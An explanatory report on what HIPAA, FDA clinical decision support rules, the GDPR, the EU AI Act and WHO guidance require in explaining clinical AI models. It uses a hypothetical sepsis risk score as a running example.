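# Explainability requirements for clinical AI under HIPAA, the GDPR and WHO guidance

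## What can be explained about a clinical model, and which rules ask for it?

Explainability requirements for clinical AI set out what the makers and users of medical software must be able to disclose or explain about it. In the United States they come mainly from HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, whose rules protect health records), the device law that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces, and a federal program that certifies health-record software. The European Union has the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act of 2024 and regulations on medical devices. The World Health Organization (WHO) has added voluntary ethical guidance for governments and developers. All of these bear on whether people can understand the software, but they differ on who should understand it and what they should understand about it.

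### Clinical models and black boxes

A clinical machine-learning model is software that estimates something about a patient, such as the chance of a disease, from patterns in the records of earlier patients. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Hall and Ordish, 2020), a report from the British health-policy institute PHG Foundation, explains that an algorithm, rather than a person, derives the model's rules from structure it finds in many examples, often without any account of what happens between input and output.

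A hypothetical hospital score predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen), heart rate and temperature. It raises an alert when the predicted risk reaches 50%. A patient comes in with a lactate of 4.2 millimoles per liter, a heart rate of 118 and a temperature of 38.1 °C. The score gives a risk of 62%, and an alert appears on the nurse's screen.

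Developers could publish such a score as a points table: two points for lactate above 4, one for a heart rate above 110, and one for a temperature above 38.5 °C, with a risk beside each total. Anyone could then add up this patient's three points and look up the 62%. Or developers could train several hundred small decision trees on past admissions and average the results. The same inputs may well produce the same 62%, but no doctor or engineer could trace how the trees together arrived at it.

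A black-box model is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow. The averaged trees are a black box because they are complex, but a model that only adds up points is also a black box if its vendor refuses to publish the points table. Hall and Ordish use the term for both. The difference matters for any legal remedy, because an order to disclose removes the secrecy but does little about complexity.

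Opacity of either sort can hide mistakes. Hall and Ordish cite two pneumonia models, one that predicted deaths and one that screened chest X-rays. Both turned out to depend on confounding factors, features that accompanied the outcome in the data without causing it. Accuracy tests on the same kind of data would probably have missed the problem, because the data would have contained the same misleading features.

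### Four things a rule can require

The most ambitious demand is for an explanation of the model's inner workings. Someone who understands these can say what score the model would give any patient, including new ones. Hall and Ordish call this global interpretability, the ability to follow the reasoning to every possible outcome, and consider it a very demanding standard. The points table meets it, but the averaged trees do not, even if the vendor publishes every line of code.

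A rule can instead call for documentation of how the developers built and tested the model. For the sepsis score, this would cover which hospitals supplied the training records, what the score is for, how many cases of sepsis it misses, how many of its alerts are false, and whether it performs worse for groups such as the very old. The test results are validation evidence. Both versions of the score can have complete documentation, because developers can record all of this even if no one can follow the calculation.

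A case-level explanation is narrower and covers only why the model gave this output for this patient, for example "The lactate was high; with a normal lactate there would have been no alert." This can be read directly from the arithmetic in the points table, but a separate method has to compute it afterwards for the trees. Hall and Ordish warn that such post-hoc explanations only approximate the model and are sometimes incomplete.

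A clinician's reasons for a decision can also be explained. A physician who starts antibiotics can defend the choice without mentioning the model, on the grounds that the patient's blood pressure was falling, a surgical wound looked infected, and one unnecessary dose would do less harm than a delay. Medicine has long relied on such reasons. Hall and Ordish write that health professionals could be regarded as human black boxes, subject to bias and impulse, and that people may forgive some of this because they can question a professional. They think opaque software needs tools that allow a similar examination, especially where safety depends on it.

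Satisfying one of these demands does not satisfy the others. For example, a vendor can fully and honestly document a model that nobody can follow, and software can show a clear reason beside every alert even if nobody has tested the score behind it. The statement that a law "requires explainable AI" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what must be explained.

### Four audiences

What should be explained also depends on who the explanation is for. In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA issued a joint set of principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The principles list the relevant audiences, including health professionals, patients, caregivers, administrators, payers and governing bodies. They recommend matching the information to each audience's needs, with technical language for some specialists and plain language for other readers.

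For a regulator, a sepsis score is explainable if an inspector can audit it. If the score misses a run of cases, the inspector needs detailed records to trace the failure to the training data, a software update or a faulty sensor. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, observes in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 post about the draft AI Act, that supervisory authorities can request far more than a patient would receive under the GDPR's transparency duties.

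Hospital managers have to decide whether to buy a product and later monitor it. They want to know whether the score works on their own patients, how to test it locally before switching it on, and what the vendor will do when performance slips. The joint principles suggest disclosing all of this. Case-level explanations would be of little use here, because managers cannot calculate an error rate from the reasons given for individual alerts.

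A clinician deals with one alert about one patient and has little time. *Before the Clinic* (2025), a paper on design principles for health-care AI, gives the example of an intensive-care doctor who receives a mortality risk score and asks which patient characteristics drove the estimate. The FDA principles likewise describe the basis of an output as valuable to people making care decisions, because it helps them assess the output critically. Under these principles, however, developers should provide it only "when this information is available and easily understood."

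Patients' questions are harder to predict. Some will ask whether the hospital used software, others what the result means for them, and others what would have changed it. Hall and Ordish expect the most common requests in health care to be for everyday and counterfactual explanations (statements of what change in the inputs would have changed the output), but add that finding the right comparison is not always easy. For example, a patient might ask whether their risk would have been lower with a normal lactate or with treatment a day earlier. The sepsis score can help answer only the question about lactate.

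These audiences depend on each other. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* (Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert, 2022) arranges them in layers. Developers must first understand their own system, then inform health professionals, who in turn inform patients. A doctor therefore cannot tell a patient what the developer never worked out or never disclosed. What patients need to know also shapes what doctors must ask of developers.

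How much explanation people want seems to depend on what the software does. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, published in November 2026, reports on a panel of 29 people who had all used AI, 24 of them at work. Thirteen had never heard of AI transparency, yet 25 rated it important or very important. The minimum transparency they would accept rose steadily from software that informs patients to software that informs clinicians, and then to software for triage, diagnosis and treatment. However, they saw the most risk in triage, which is roughly where a sepsis alert belongs. The panel was small and self-selected, so the results don't represent patients or clinicians in general.

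### The vocabulary, and how writers use it

Five terms distinguish these matters. *Transparency* means disclosing facts about a system, such as that a hospital uses it, what it is for, how its makers built and tested it, and how well it performs. *Interpretability* means that a person can follow a model's workings directly, as with the points table. *Explainability* means that someone can give an account of why a model produced an output. A model can be explainable without being interpretable, as the averaged trees may be. *Intelligibility* means that the intended audience can understand and use that account. A chart of input weights might be intelligible to a data scientist but not to the patient. *Outcome justification* means giving reasons that support a decision without describing the model's inner workings, as the physician did for starting antibiotics.

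Few authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" in the same way. Kiseleva and colleagues found that some computer scientists treat the two as synonyms, some treat interpretability as the broader term, and some treat explainability as the broader one. They take the second view themselves, defining explainability as the ability to provide explanations and interpretability as the ability to comprehend, which makes interpretability a property of the person looking at the model rather than of the model. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency NIST is now revising, matches each term to a question: transparency covers "what happened" in the system, explainability covers "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability covers "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. *Before the Clinic* uses "interpretability" for the drivers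 of a single prediction, which amount to a case-level explanation.

Definitions of "transparency" vary just as much. The FDA and its partners define it as the degree to which appropriate information reaches the relevant audiences, including the model's logic "when available". Under that definition, the averaged trees can be highly transparent. They would not be under the definition proposed in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), which requires that people without a technical background can understand the system's internal mechanisms. The same paper criticizes writers for often using interpretability and explainability interchangeably and urges lawmakers to distinguish the terms clearly. The WHO's 2021 guidance makes intelligibility the goal and treats transparency and explainability as two ways of reaching it. The guidance is available from the International Telecommunication Union,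 a United Nations agency, as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022).

EU legislators have not settled what transparency means. Kiseleva and colleagues examined ten EU laws, in fields from financial markets to working conditions, and found that all ten required transparency but none defined it. The AI Act describes transparency in one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), but the wording varies within the Act. Article 13, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires that deployers, the bodies that use a high-risk system, be able to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately." *Recital 72* refers to deployers' understanding of how the system works, which seems to require more. For example, a nurse who knows that a score of 62% means "see this patient now" may be able to interpret the output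 without understanding how the system works.

A hospital can have separate transparency duties under the GDPR and the AI Act. The AEPD pointed out that the GDPR requires the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, to be transparent to the people whose data it processes. Under the AI Act, transparency is mainly a duty that the provider, the body that places the system on the market, owes to the deployer. In the AEPD's view, a hospital that only forwarded the vendor's technical information to a sepsis patient would not have met its GDPR duty.

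### The instruments

The texts also differ in legal force. Statutes and regulations bind the parties they cover. EU recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no duties. The FDA describes the 2024 joint device principles as considerations for good practice. The ITU edition of the WHO guidance carries a notice that it is an informative publication.

Even the binding rules are limited in scope and timing. In *Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of US law as of April 2019, McNair and Price (2019) note that HIPAA matters to an AI system only to the extent that its development or use involves health information that HIPAA covers. They also describe an exemption from device law for some clinical decision support (software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care). One condition is that the professional can independently review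 the basis for a recommendation. In the EU, the annotated *Article 13* on the AI Act Documents site gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the starting dates for different groups of high-risk systems.

Several laws can apply to one product. If a hospital in Lyon bought the sepsis score, the GDPR would govern its use of patients' data, while device law and the AI Act could both govern the software.

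| Instrument | Who must comply | Legal force | Whose understanding it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA (US) | Health plans, claims clearinghouses, most health-care providers, and contractors that handle records for them | Binding | The patient, as a reader of their own records |
| FDA device law (US) | Manufacturers of medical devices, including some software | Statute and regulations bind; FDA guidance does not | The FDA's reviewers and the clinician who uses the product |
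| Health-software certification (US) | Vendors that seek certification | Binding on those vendors; certification itself is voluntary | Clinicians and hospitals that use the software |
| GDPR (EU) | Controllers, such as hospitals, and firms that process data for them | Binding | The patient, as the person whose data the hospital processes |
| AI Act (EU) | Providers and deployers | Binding; duties for high-risk systems start in 2027 and 2028 | Mainly the deployer; in some cases the affected person |
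| Device law (EU) | Manufacturers of medical devices and diagnostic tests | Binding | The bodies that assess devices and the professionals who use them |
| WHO guidance | Nobody; it addresses governments, developers and health institutions | Not binding | Developers, users and regulators |

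## Does HIPAA require a clinical model to be explainable?

HIPAA does not require anyone to explain how a clinical model works or why it gave a particular output. The relevant regulations under HIPAA are the Privacy Rule, which governs how hospitals and insurers use and disclose health information, and the Security Rule, which governs how they protect electronic records. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes both, and its Office for Civil Rights enforces them. However, the Privacy Rule gives patients a right to see records about themselves, which they could use to obtain much of the data stored when a model calculates a sepsis score.

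### Who must comply

Health plans, clearinghouses and providers bound by HIPAA are called "covered entities", and their contractors are called "business associates". The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) defines business associates to include outside firms that create, receive, maintain or transmit protected health information (identifiable health information that HIPAA covers) on a covered entity's behalf, for purposes such as billing, quality assurance or data analysis.

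A company that runs the sepsis score on its own servers, using data the hospital sends it, is therefore a business associate. A company that sells the hospital a copy of the software and never handles patient data probably isn't. A company whose chatbot patients consult on their own initiative isn't one either. HHS has just added a similar distinction to the Privacy Rule. According to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026), the revised rule defines a "personal health application" as a consumer-directed app that neither a covered entity nor a business associate manages.

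In comments to HHS, the privacy group EPIC (2026) objected to this gap, arguing that companies can use unregulated AI in harmful and opaque ways. It attached part of a report titled *Beyond HIPAA*. But bringing more companies under HIPAA would not make their models easier to understand, because HIPAA's duties concern data.

### What the two rules regulate

The Privacy Rule allows a hospital to run the sepsis score on a patient's data without asking permission, because treatment is a permitted use. It also allows, but does not require, the hospital to validate the score against its own past cases. The eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* includes quality assessment and outcomes evaluation in "health care operations," another permitted use, provided that producing generalizable knowledge is not the main purpose.

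HIPAA protects a model's output in a patient's chart, such as a predicted risk of 62%, the same way it protects a blood pressure reading. The Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026) notes that the requirements are generally the same for all protected health information, with psychotherapy notes as one exception.

Every provider with a direct treatment relationship must give patients a notice of privacy practices (section 164.520). The notice must describe how the provider may use information for treatment, payment and operations, with at least one example of each (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). A hospital could give "We share your test results with specialists who treat you" as its treatment example, so it can comply without mentioning that it uses predictive software. *Updated HIPAA Privacy Notices Required*, by the law firm Kaufman & Canoles, explains that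 HHS made providers revise their notices by 16 February 2026 to align the rules on substance-use records.

Patients can also ask a hospital to amend their records (section 164.526). If a nurse typed a lactate of 4.2 when the laboratory had reported 2.4, the patient could ask for a correction, but the section does not require anyone to run the score again on the corrected lactate. The hospital may refuse an amendment if the record is accurate and complete. It must then explain the refusal in plain language, but the section does not require it to explain the score. A hospital could also argue that "62%" is an accurate record of what the software calculated, even if the patient never had sepsis.

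The Security Rule's audit controls (section 164.312) require hospitals and business associates to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems holding electronic health information. These records help investigators find snooping or intrusion. For the sepsis score, a log might show that a nurse opened the alert at 3:14 a.m. and that an administrator changed a setting the day before, but it would not show why the patient's risk was 62%.

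The Security Rule also requires a risk analysis, an assessment of the threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic records. A firm called MMG failed to conduct a thorough one and, in a settlement, paid $10,000 and accepted three years of federal monitoring (Physicians Practice, 2026). The sum was low because of the firm's finances. The same article discusses including ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health in the yearly analysis. Such an analysis would cover where patients' data go and who could access them, and a hospital could complete it as easily for a black-box model as for a points table.

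### The right to see records used in decisions

HIPAA comes closest to a right to an explanation in section 164.524, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *§164.524 Access of individuals to protected health information* (2026). The section gives people a right to inspect and copy protected health information about themselves in a "designated record set" for as long as the set contains it. The exceptions are psychotherapy notes and material compiled for legal proceedings.

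The designated record set has three parts: a provider's medical and billing records; a health plan's enrollment, payment, claims and case-management records; and any group of records that a covered entity, or someone acting for it, uses "in whole or in part" to make decisions about individuals. The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, traces the idea to the Privacy Act, the 1974 law on federal agencies' records, and notes that a record needs to fit only one of the three parts. A record used in decisions therefore counts even if it isn't in the patient's chart.

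HHS reads the third part broadly. A paper on returning research results to study participants, HHS (2015), reports the department's view that this part covers more than treatment decisions. According to the trade report *HHS Offers Guidance to Patients on Accessing Their Protected Health Information*, HHS guidance also includes records used to make decisions about anyone, whether or not the hospital used them for the person asking.

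HIPAA's right of access covers only information that already exists. In its guidance on what patients can access, HHS states that a covered entity need not create new information, "such as explanatory materials or analyses", that is not already in the designated record set. Under the 2021 text of the regulation, a hospital may, but need not, provide an explanation of the records if the patient agrees in advance to receive it and to pay any fee.

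### What the sepsis patient could obtain

The patient can certainly get the lactate, heart rate and temperature used as inputs, because these are ordinary entries in a medical record, and HHS lists laboratory reports and clinical notes among the things patients may see. Whether the patient can get the other items has to be inferred, because the HHS guidance discusses laboratory tests and drug lists rather than risk scores.

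If the hospital saved the 62% score in the chart, it is part of the medical record. If only the vendor saved it, the third part of the definition should still cover it, because the vendor keeps the record for the hospital, which used the score to decide on care. If the software displayed the score and then discarded it, there is nothing to request.

The best official analogy is laboratory testing. In an answer about genomic tests, last reviewed in September 2026, HHS says the designated record set includes the underlying information generated during a test as well as the report. A laboratory that sequences a person's DNA must, on request, provide the finished report, the full gene variant information and anything else in the set about that test. By the same reasoning, the sepsis patient could ask for each hourly score behind the alert, any values the software filled in for missing measurements,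 and perhaps the stored predictions of the individual decision trees.

The analogy has limits. Gene variants are facts about the patient's body that a geneticist can interpret without the laboratory's software, whereas the output of tree number 212 means little to anyone who doesn't have the model. The HHS answer also concerns information generated by the test, so it doesn't support a claim to the laboratory's sequencing software or, by extension, to the vendor's code.

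Access could also depend on timing. In *Is a clinical laboratory required to provide an individual with access*, the HHS Office for Civil Rights explains that a test report becomes part of the designated record set only when it is complete, but that other information about the test may be accessible earlier. A score that updates every hour never has a final version, so a hospital would have a weak case for withholding yesterday's values on the grounds that the patient is still in intensive care.

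An alert-log entry showing when the alert fired and how the nurse responded looks like a record used in the patient's care. A log that engineers use only to count false alarms looks more like the quality-assessment records that HHS places outside the designated record set. Similarly, HHS says that patients have no right to a health plan's internal memos about how it developed its formulary (the list of drugs it covers), but they can get their own prescription records even if the plan used them to develop it. Likewise, the sepsis patient can get their lactate results even if they can't get the engineers' study of the alerts.

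The harder case is a patient who had sepsis but whose score stayed at 40%, below the alert threshold. The hospital might argue that nobody used the score because nobody saw it. The patient could answer that the hospital relies on the scores to decide whom to examine first, and that the guidance includes decision records even when the hospital did not use them for the person asking. The patient seems to have the better argument, provided the hospital had switched the alerts on. If the hospital was only testing the software and no clinician saw the results, the scores would probably count as quality-assessment records.

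A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. For this patient, it might start from an average risk of 15% and add 31 percentage points for lactate, 14 for heart rate and 2 for temperature, for a total of 62%. If the software saved this breakdown and showed it to the nurse, the breakdown probably belongs to the designated record set for the same reasons as the score. If the software never calculated one, the hospital can decline to produce it, because that would be a new analysis.

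Under HIPAA, a patient is entitled to an explanation of a model's output in their own case only if the vendor designed the software to save one. The hospital must then provide a copy of the numbers, but it doesn't have to help the patient understand them.

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine its output, such as the points in a points table. The hospital uses them to make decisions, but the regulation defines a "record" as information that includes protected health information, and the right of access covers only such information about the person asking. "Two points for lactate above 4" is not information about any patient. Neither are the model's decision trees or the vendor's accuracy tests. Even if a model had memorized fragments of its training records, a patient could claim only the fragments about themselves, which would not explain the score. The GDPR's right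 of access, by contrast, also covers meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions.

The patient can therefore use section 164.524 to find out what the software recorded about them, and sometimes why, but not how the model works. The answer may also come too late to affect their care, since a hospital currently has 30 days to respond.

### Official statements and rule changes

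HHS has addressed AI mainly through laws other than HIPAA. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, a letter from its Office for Civil Rights dated 10 January 2025, urged the health sector to prevent discrimination in the use of AI tools. The letter also reminded organizations that their use of AI must comply with existing HIPAA duties, according to the trade report *Feds Tell Health Sector to Watch for Bias in AI Decisions*. In December 2025, HHS asked the public how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. It has since published an update on its plans, which The HIPAA Journal covers in *HHS Provides Update on its Artificial Intelligence RFI*.

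HHS has also changed the Privacy Rule itself. It published the final text on 19 November 2026, and the changes take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a December 2026 report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. HHS says the changes are meant to improve care coordination and make access easier for patients. The deadline for answering an access request falls from 30 days to 15 on 19 July 2027, according to HIPAA Path's *HIPAA's 15-Day Access Rule Is an Operational Test*. One extension is still possible.

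According to Pennic, the new rule also defines an "electronic health record" to include records that clinicians and their staff create, gather, manage or consult. A sepsis score that a nurse consulted seems to fit this definition, which might strengthen the case for access to stored scores. But a shorter deadline and a clearer definition would not require a hospital to generate an explanation that its software never saved.

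A separate Security Rule proposal, which HHS published in January 2025, does concern AI. A legal article excerpted in PogoWasRight's *AI in Health Care* explains that it would require a written inventory of technology, including AI software that handles electronic health information, as well as closer risk analysis and prompt repair of known vulnerabilities. Business associates would have to comply too. An inspector could learn from the inventory that a hospital runs a sepsis score and which data the score uses.

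The proposal is not law, and HHS has taken it off its current agenda. *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), from the EHR Association, a trade group for health-record vendors, reports a delay until July 2027 or later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), expects HHS to adopt only some of the proposal, probably the less controversial parts.

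### Why people think HIPAA requires explainable AI

HIPAA does not require explainability, though some vendors market it as a HIPAA requirement. Their mistake is understandable. HIPAA's "audit controls" concern activity in a computer system, but the term can sound like a duty to audit the model's reasoning. The right to see records used in decisions can be mistaken for a right to the reasons for those decisions. HIPAA is also the best-known American health-data law, so people may attribute to it duties that come from FDA device law or the certification of health-record software.

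Confusion between proposals and law probably adds to this. Webkorps' *The State of Healthcare AI Compliance in 2026*, a software vendor's guide for hospital executives, presents the proposed Security Rule changes as already in force, stating that "all safeguards are now mandatory." Kennedy (2026), the founder of another vendor, correctly calls the rule a proposal but writes that AI would have to be "proven safe" before it comes near patient data. The inventory and risk-analysis duties concern the security of records, so a hospital could meet them with a model that predicts sepsis badly.

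A hospital that wants explanations from its vendor can still ask for them in the contract. HIPAA requires a written agreement with each business associate, and the parties can add binding terms on saved scores, feature attributions or test results. Patients would probably be able to get any explanations the software saved about them.

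## When must clinicians be able to check the basis of a recommendation under FDA rules?

US device law comes closer than HIPAA to requiring explanations, but only as a condition of an exemption. A developer can sell some decision-support software without FDA review if the professional using it can check the basis of its recommendations. Software that doesn't meet this condition can still be sold as a medical device.

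### The four criteria

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January 2026, sets out how the agency reads the section. The developer must intend the software to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (one that tests samples such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a system that acquires signals, such as a heart monitor.
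2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as practice guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

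The criteria concern the developer's intentions, so a product probably would not lose its exemption just because a doctor accepted its suggestions without checking them.

Criterion 1 keeps much of clinical AI under device regulation, however good its explanations are. Software that looks for tumors on a CT scan is a device even if it outlines each tumor and lists its reasons. The FDA had authorized about 1,600 AI-based devices by September 2026, more of them in radiology than in any other field, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Exempt software may use a laboratory result, such as a potassium level from the patient's chart, but software that calculates the level from the test's raw signal fails Criterion 1.

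Criterion 3 covers only advice to professionals, so software that advises patients or caregivers is a device. The section does not give the sepsis patient a right to an explanation.

Developers make the first judgment about whether their products qualify. This can be difficult, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

### What the professional must be able to review

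The statute does not define the "basis" of a recommendation, so the FDA gives developers four recommendations of its own. These are not binding, and developers may use another approach if it also enables independent review.

The software or its labeling should first state the intended use, including which professionals should use the product and for which patients. Software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the requirement for independent review, because the FDA thinks the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation.

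The developer should also identify the inputs and explain in plain language how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need. If a tool uses a blood test, for instance, the doctor should know which test it is and whether a month-old result is recent enough.

The developer should next explain in plain language how it built and validated the algorithm. This explanation should summarize the general approach, describe the data well enough for professionals to judge whether the data represent their own patients, and report the results of clinical studies. Those results should let the reader identify groups of patients for whom the developer has not tested the algorithm or for whom its performance varies widely.

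The FDA's last recommendation is that the output should present the relevant facts about the individual patient and any unknowns, such as a missing or corrupted input value. The FDA adds that it helps professionals to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline.

A developer can do all this without an interpretable model. The FDA lists "AI/ML techniques", along with expert panels and statistical modeling, as examples of a general approach that the developer may summarize. It makes the same recommendations for complex and proprietary software as for any other. Suppose a non-urgent risk tool averages the results of several hundred decision trees. Its developer could state that the trees were trained on 40,000 admissions at six hospitals, report how often the tool was wrong, and display the patient's inputs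 and flag any that were missing. Doctors could not trace the calculation, but they would have the kinds of information that the FDA lists.

Professionals need to see a model's sources, its data and test results, and the facts about their patient. Some commentary suggests a stricter test. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), an article for clinicians, describes the requirement as a "glass box", which is misleading if it suggests that professionals must be able to see into the model. The article also mentions the FDA's continued authority over opaque models.

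Summarizing a tool's method and data may not be enough to keep the FDA from classing it as a device. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and disclosed its purpose, users, patient population and a summary of its performance. The FDA still classes it as a device, for three reasons. The developer did not adequately disclose which information the tool takes from the record. It gave no details on whether the development and validation data were independent, or on how the cases were distributed by site, ethnicity or breast density. And the doctor could not find out which key variables influenced the recommendation.

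The third reason comes close to requiring an explanation of each case. A developer with a black-box model might try to satisfy it with feature attributions, but the FDA does not prescribe a method or set a standard for how faithfully the explanation must reflect the model.

### Kidney disease, COPD and two ranked lists

The FDA's kidney example is a tool that lists treatment options for end-stage renal disease, in which the kidneys have almost stopped working. It applies published practice guidelines to the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics in the patient's record. The decision is not urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to understand the guidelines. The output shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each treatment and whether any expected input was missing.

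With that information, the doctor can check whether the guideline supports the suggestion. This is a form of outcome justification, since the guideline gives reasons for the treatment regardless of how the software arrived at it.

The second example, for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease), does not depend on a guideline. The software takes a patient's age and average daily step count and lists follow-up options, such as an office visit, a chest CT or a breathing test. The doctor receives a plain-language summary of how the algorithm uses the two inputs, and validation studies where appropriate. The output also compares the patient's averages over time with those of similar patients in the database, and warns about days with missing data or highly variable counts.

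A doctor could use this information to judge whether to trust the result, though they might not be able to recompute it. If the patient's steps fell by half in March because of a broken ankle, the doctor would know that the drop had little to do with the lungs.

Two further examples show that tools could use the same ranking algorithm and still differ on Criterion 4 because of what they disclose. One tool ranks cancer drugs and the other ranks depression treatments, both by analyzing outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. The cancer tool meets Criterion 4 because it gives the doctor the full study reports, a brief summary of each study's strength, the basis of the ranking, the studies that best match the patient, and the drugs' warnings. The depression tool fails because it does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies or considerations such as warnings.

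### Why the sepsis alert remains a device

The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and raises an alarm. The FDA says this software fails Criterion 3 because it provides a specific diagnostic output or directive, and fails Criterion 4 because the alarm supports a time-critical decision.

The hospital's sepsis alert would still be a device even if its score were a published points table, which a nurse could use to add up the patient's three points in a few seconds and see exactly where the 62% came from.

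The score might also fail Criterion 1. The FDA treats hourly heart-rate and oxygen measurements as a pattern, but generally doesn't treat routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters that way. If a sepsis score is recalculated every hour from a new heart rate, its inputs look more like a pattern.

The FDA objects to urgent uses because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It reasons that this bias grows when there is no time to consider other information. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the agency supports this concern with a single aeronautics paper from 2004, and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice. The criticism of the thin citation is fair, but it does not show that clinicians under pressure check the software's recommendations. Researchers have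 since run experiments to test whether they do.

It is also unclear how soon a predicted event must be to count as urgent. The FDA would not regulate a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. It would also not regulate a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that developers cannot tell which time frames in between would require review.

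### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 guidance

The FDA published its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022 and replaced it on 6 January 2026. A minor correction on 29 January removed leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of Criterion 3.

The main change concerns enforcement discretion, meaning the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a product even though they apply.

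| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives a single recommendation | A device | Still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a specific disease | A device | Enforcement discretion in some cases, such as longer-term cardiovascular risk |
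| Time-critical decisions | Fail Criterion 3 | Fail Criterion 4 |
| Account of the algorithm | Its logic or methods, in plain language | A summary of the general approach, which could include the logic or methods |

Commentators disagree about what the first change means. Cooley writes that software that gives a single recommendation can now count as exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger write that such software still fails Criterion 3 and that the FDA has merely chosen not to regulate it. The guidance's text supports the second reading, and the difference matters to developers because the FDA could later reverse that choice. Under either reading, the professional must still be able to review the basis of the recommendation.

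Critics of the 2022 guidance mainly thought it was too strict. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute. Developers seemed to have to offer a list of options even where good practice allowed only one. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb and others feared developers would deliberately limit their products to avoid device regulation. Gonzalez and Newberger add that the disclosure requirements seemed "virtually impossible to meet", especially for companies that wanted to protect proprietary technology.

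Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented the new guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. The FDA now advises developers to avoid overloading professionals with information, to put what is most relevant to the decision first, and to make further detail available when appropriate. This suits a doctor who has ten minutes per patient. It also lets a company describe its algorithm in more general terms, which Gonzalez and Newberger welcome.

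They are less comfortable with the rest. The FDA made the changes without asking for public comment. They question whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. Covington objects that the FDA never explains how to determine that only one option is "clinically appropriate" and does not address proprietary algorithms or new kinds of data. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes the policy on urgent decisions as unchanged, because the FDA only moved it from one criterion to another.

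In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, safety researchers Goodman and Morgan (2026) doubt that a reviewable basis is enough. They expect many generative AI tools to reach clinics without the FDA vetting that the earlier policy would probably have required. They want studies of how software should present its findings to doctors, for example whether it should list every plausible diagnosis or only the most likely. Even an accurate, traceable explanation can include too little information, so that a doctor may miss something, or too much, which can bury the important detail or lead to needless tests.

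### What the FDA asks of software that is a device

Once software counts as a device, its developer no longer has to satisfy Criterion 4. The FDA then assesses whether the device is safe and effective for its intended use. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) pathway, which Mesko describes as a streamlined process for products similar to existing ones. The vendor of the sepsis score could seek authorization for the averaged trees using validation evidence, without making them interpretable.

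The FDA addresses transparency mainly through labeling and good-practice advice. Under the 2024 joint principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's limitations, including known biases, and, when available, the model's logic. A manufacturer can therefore follow the principles and still sell a black-box device.

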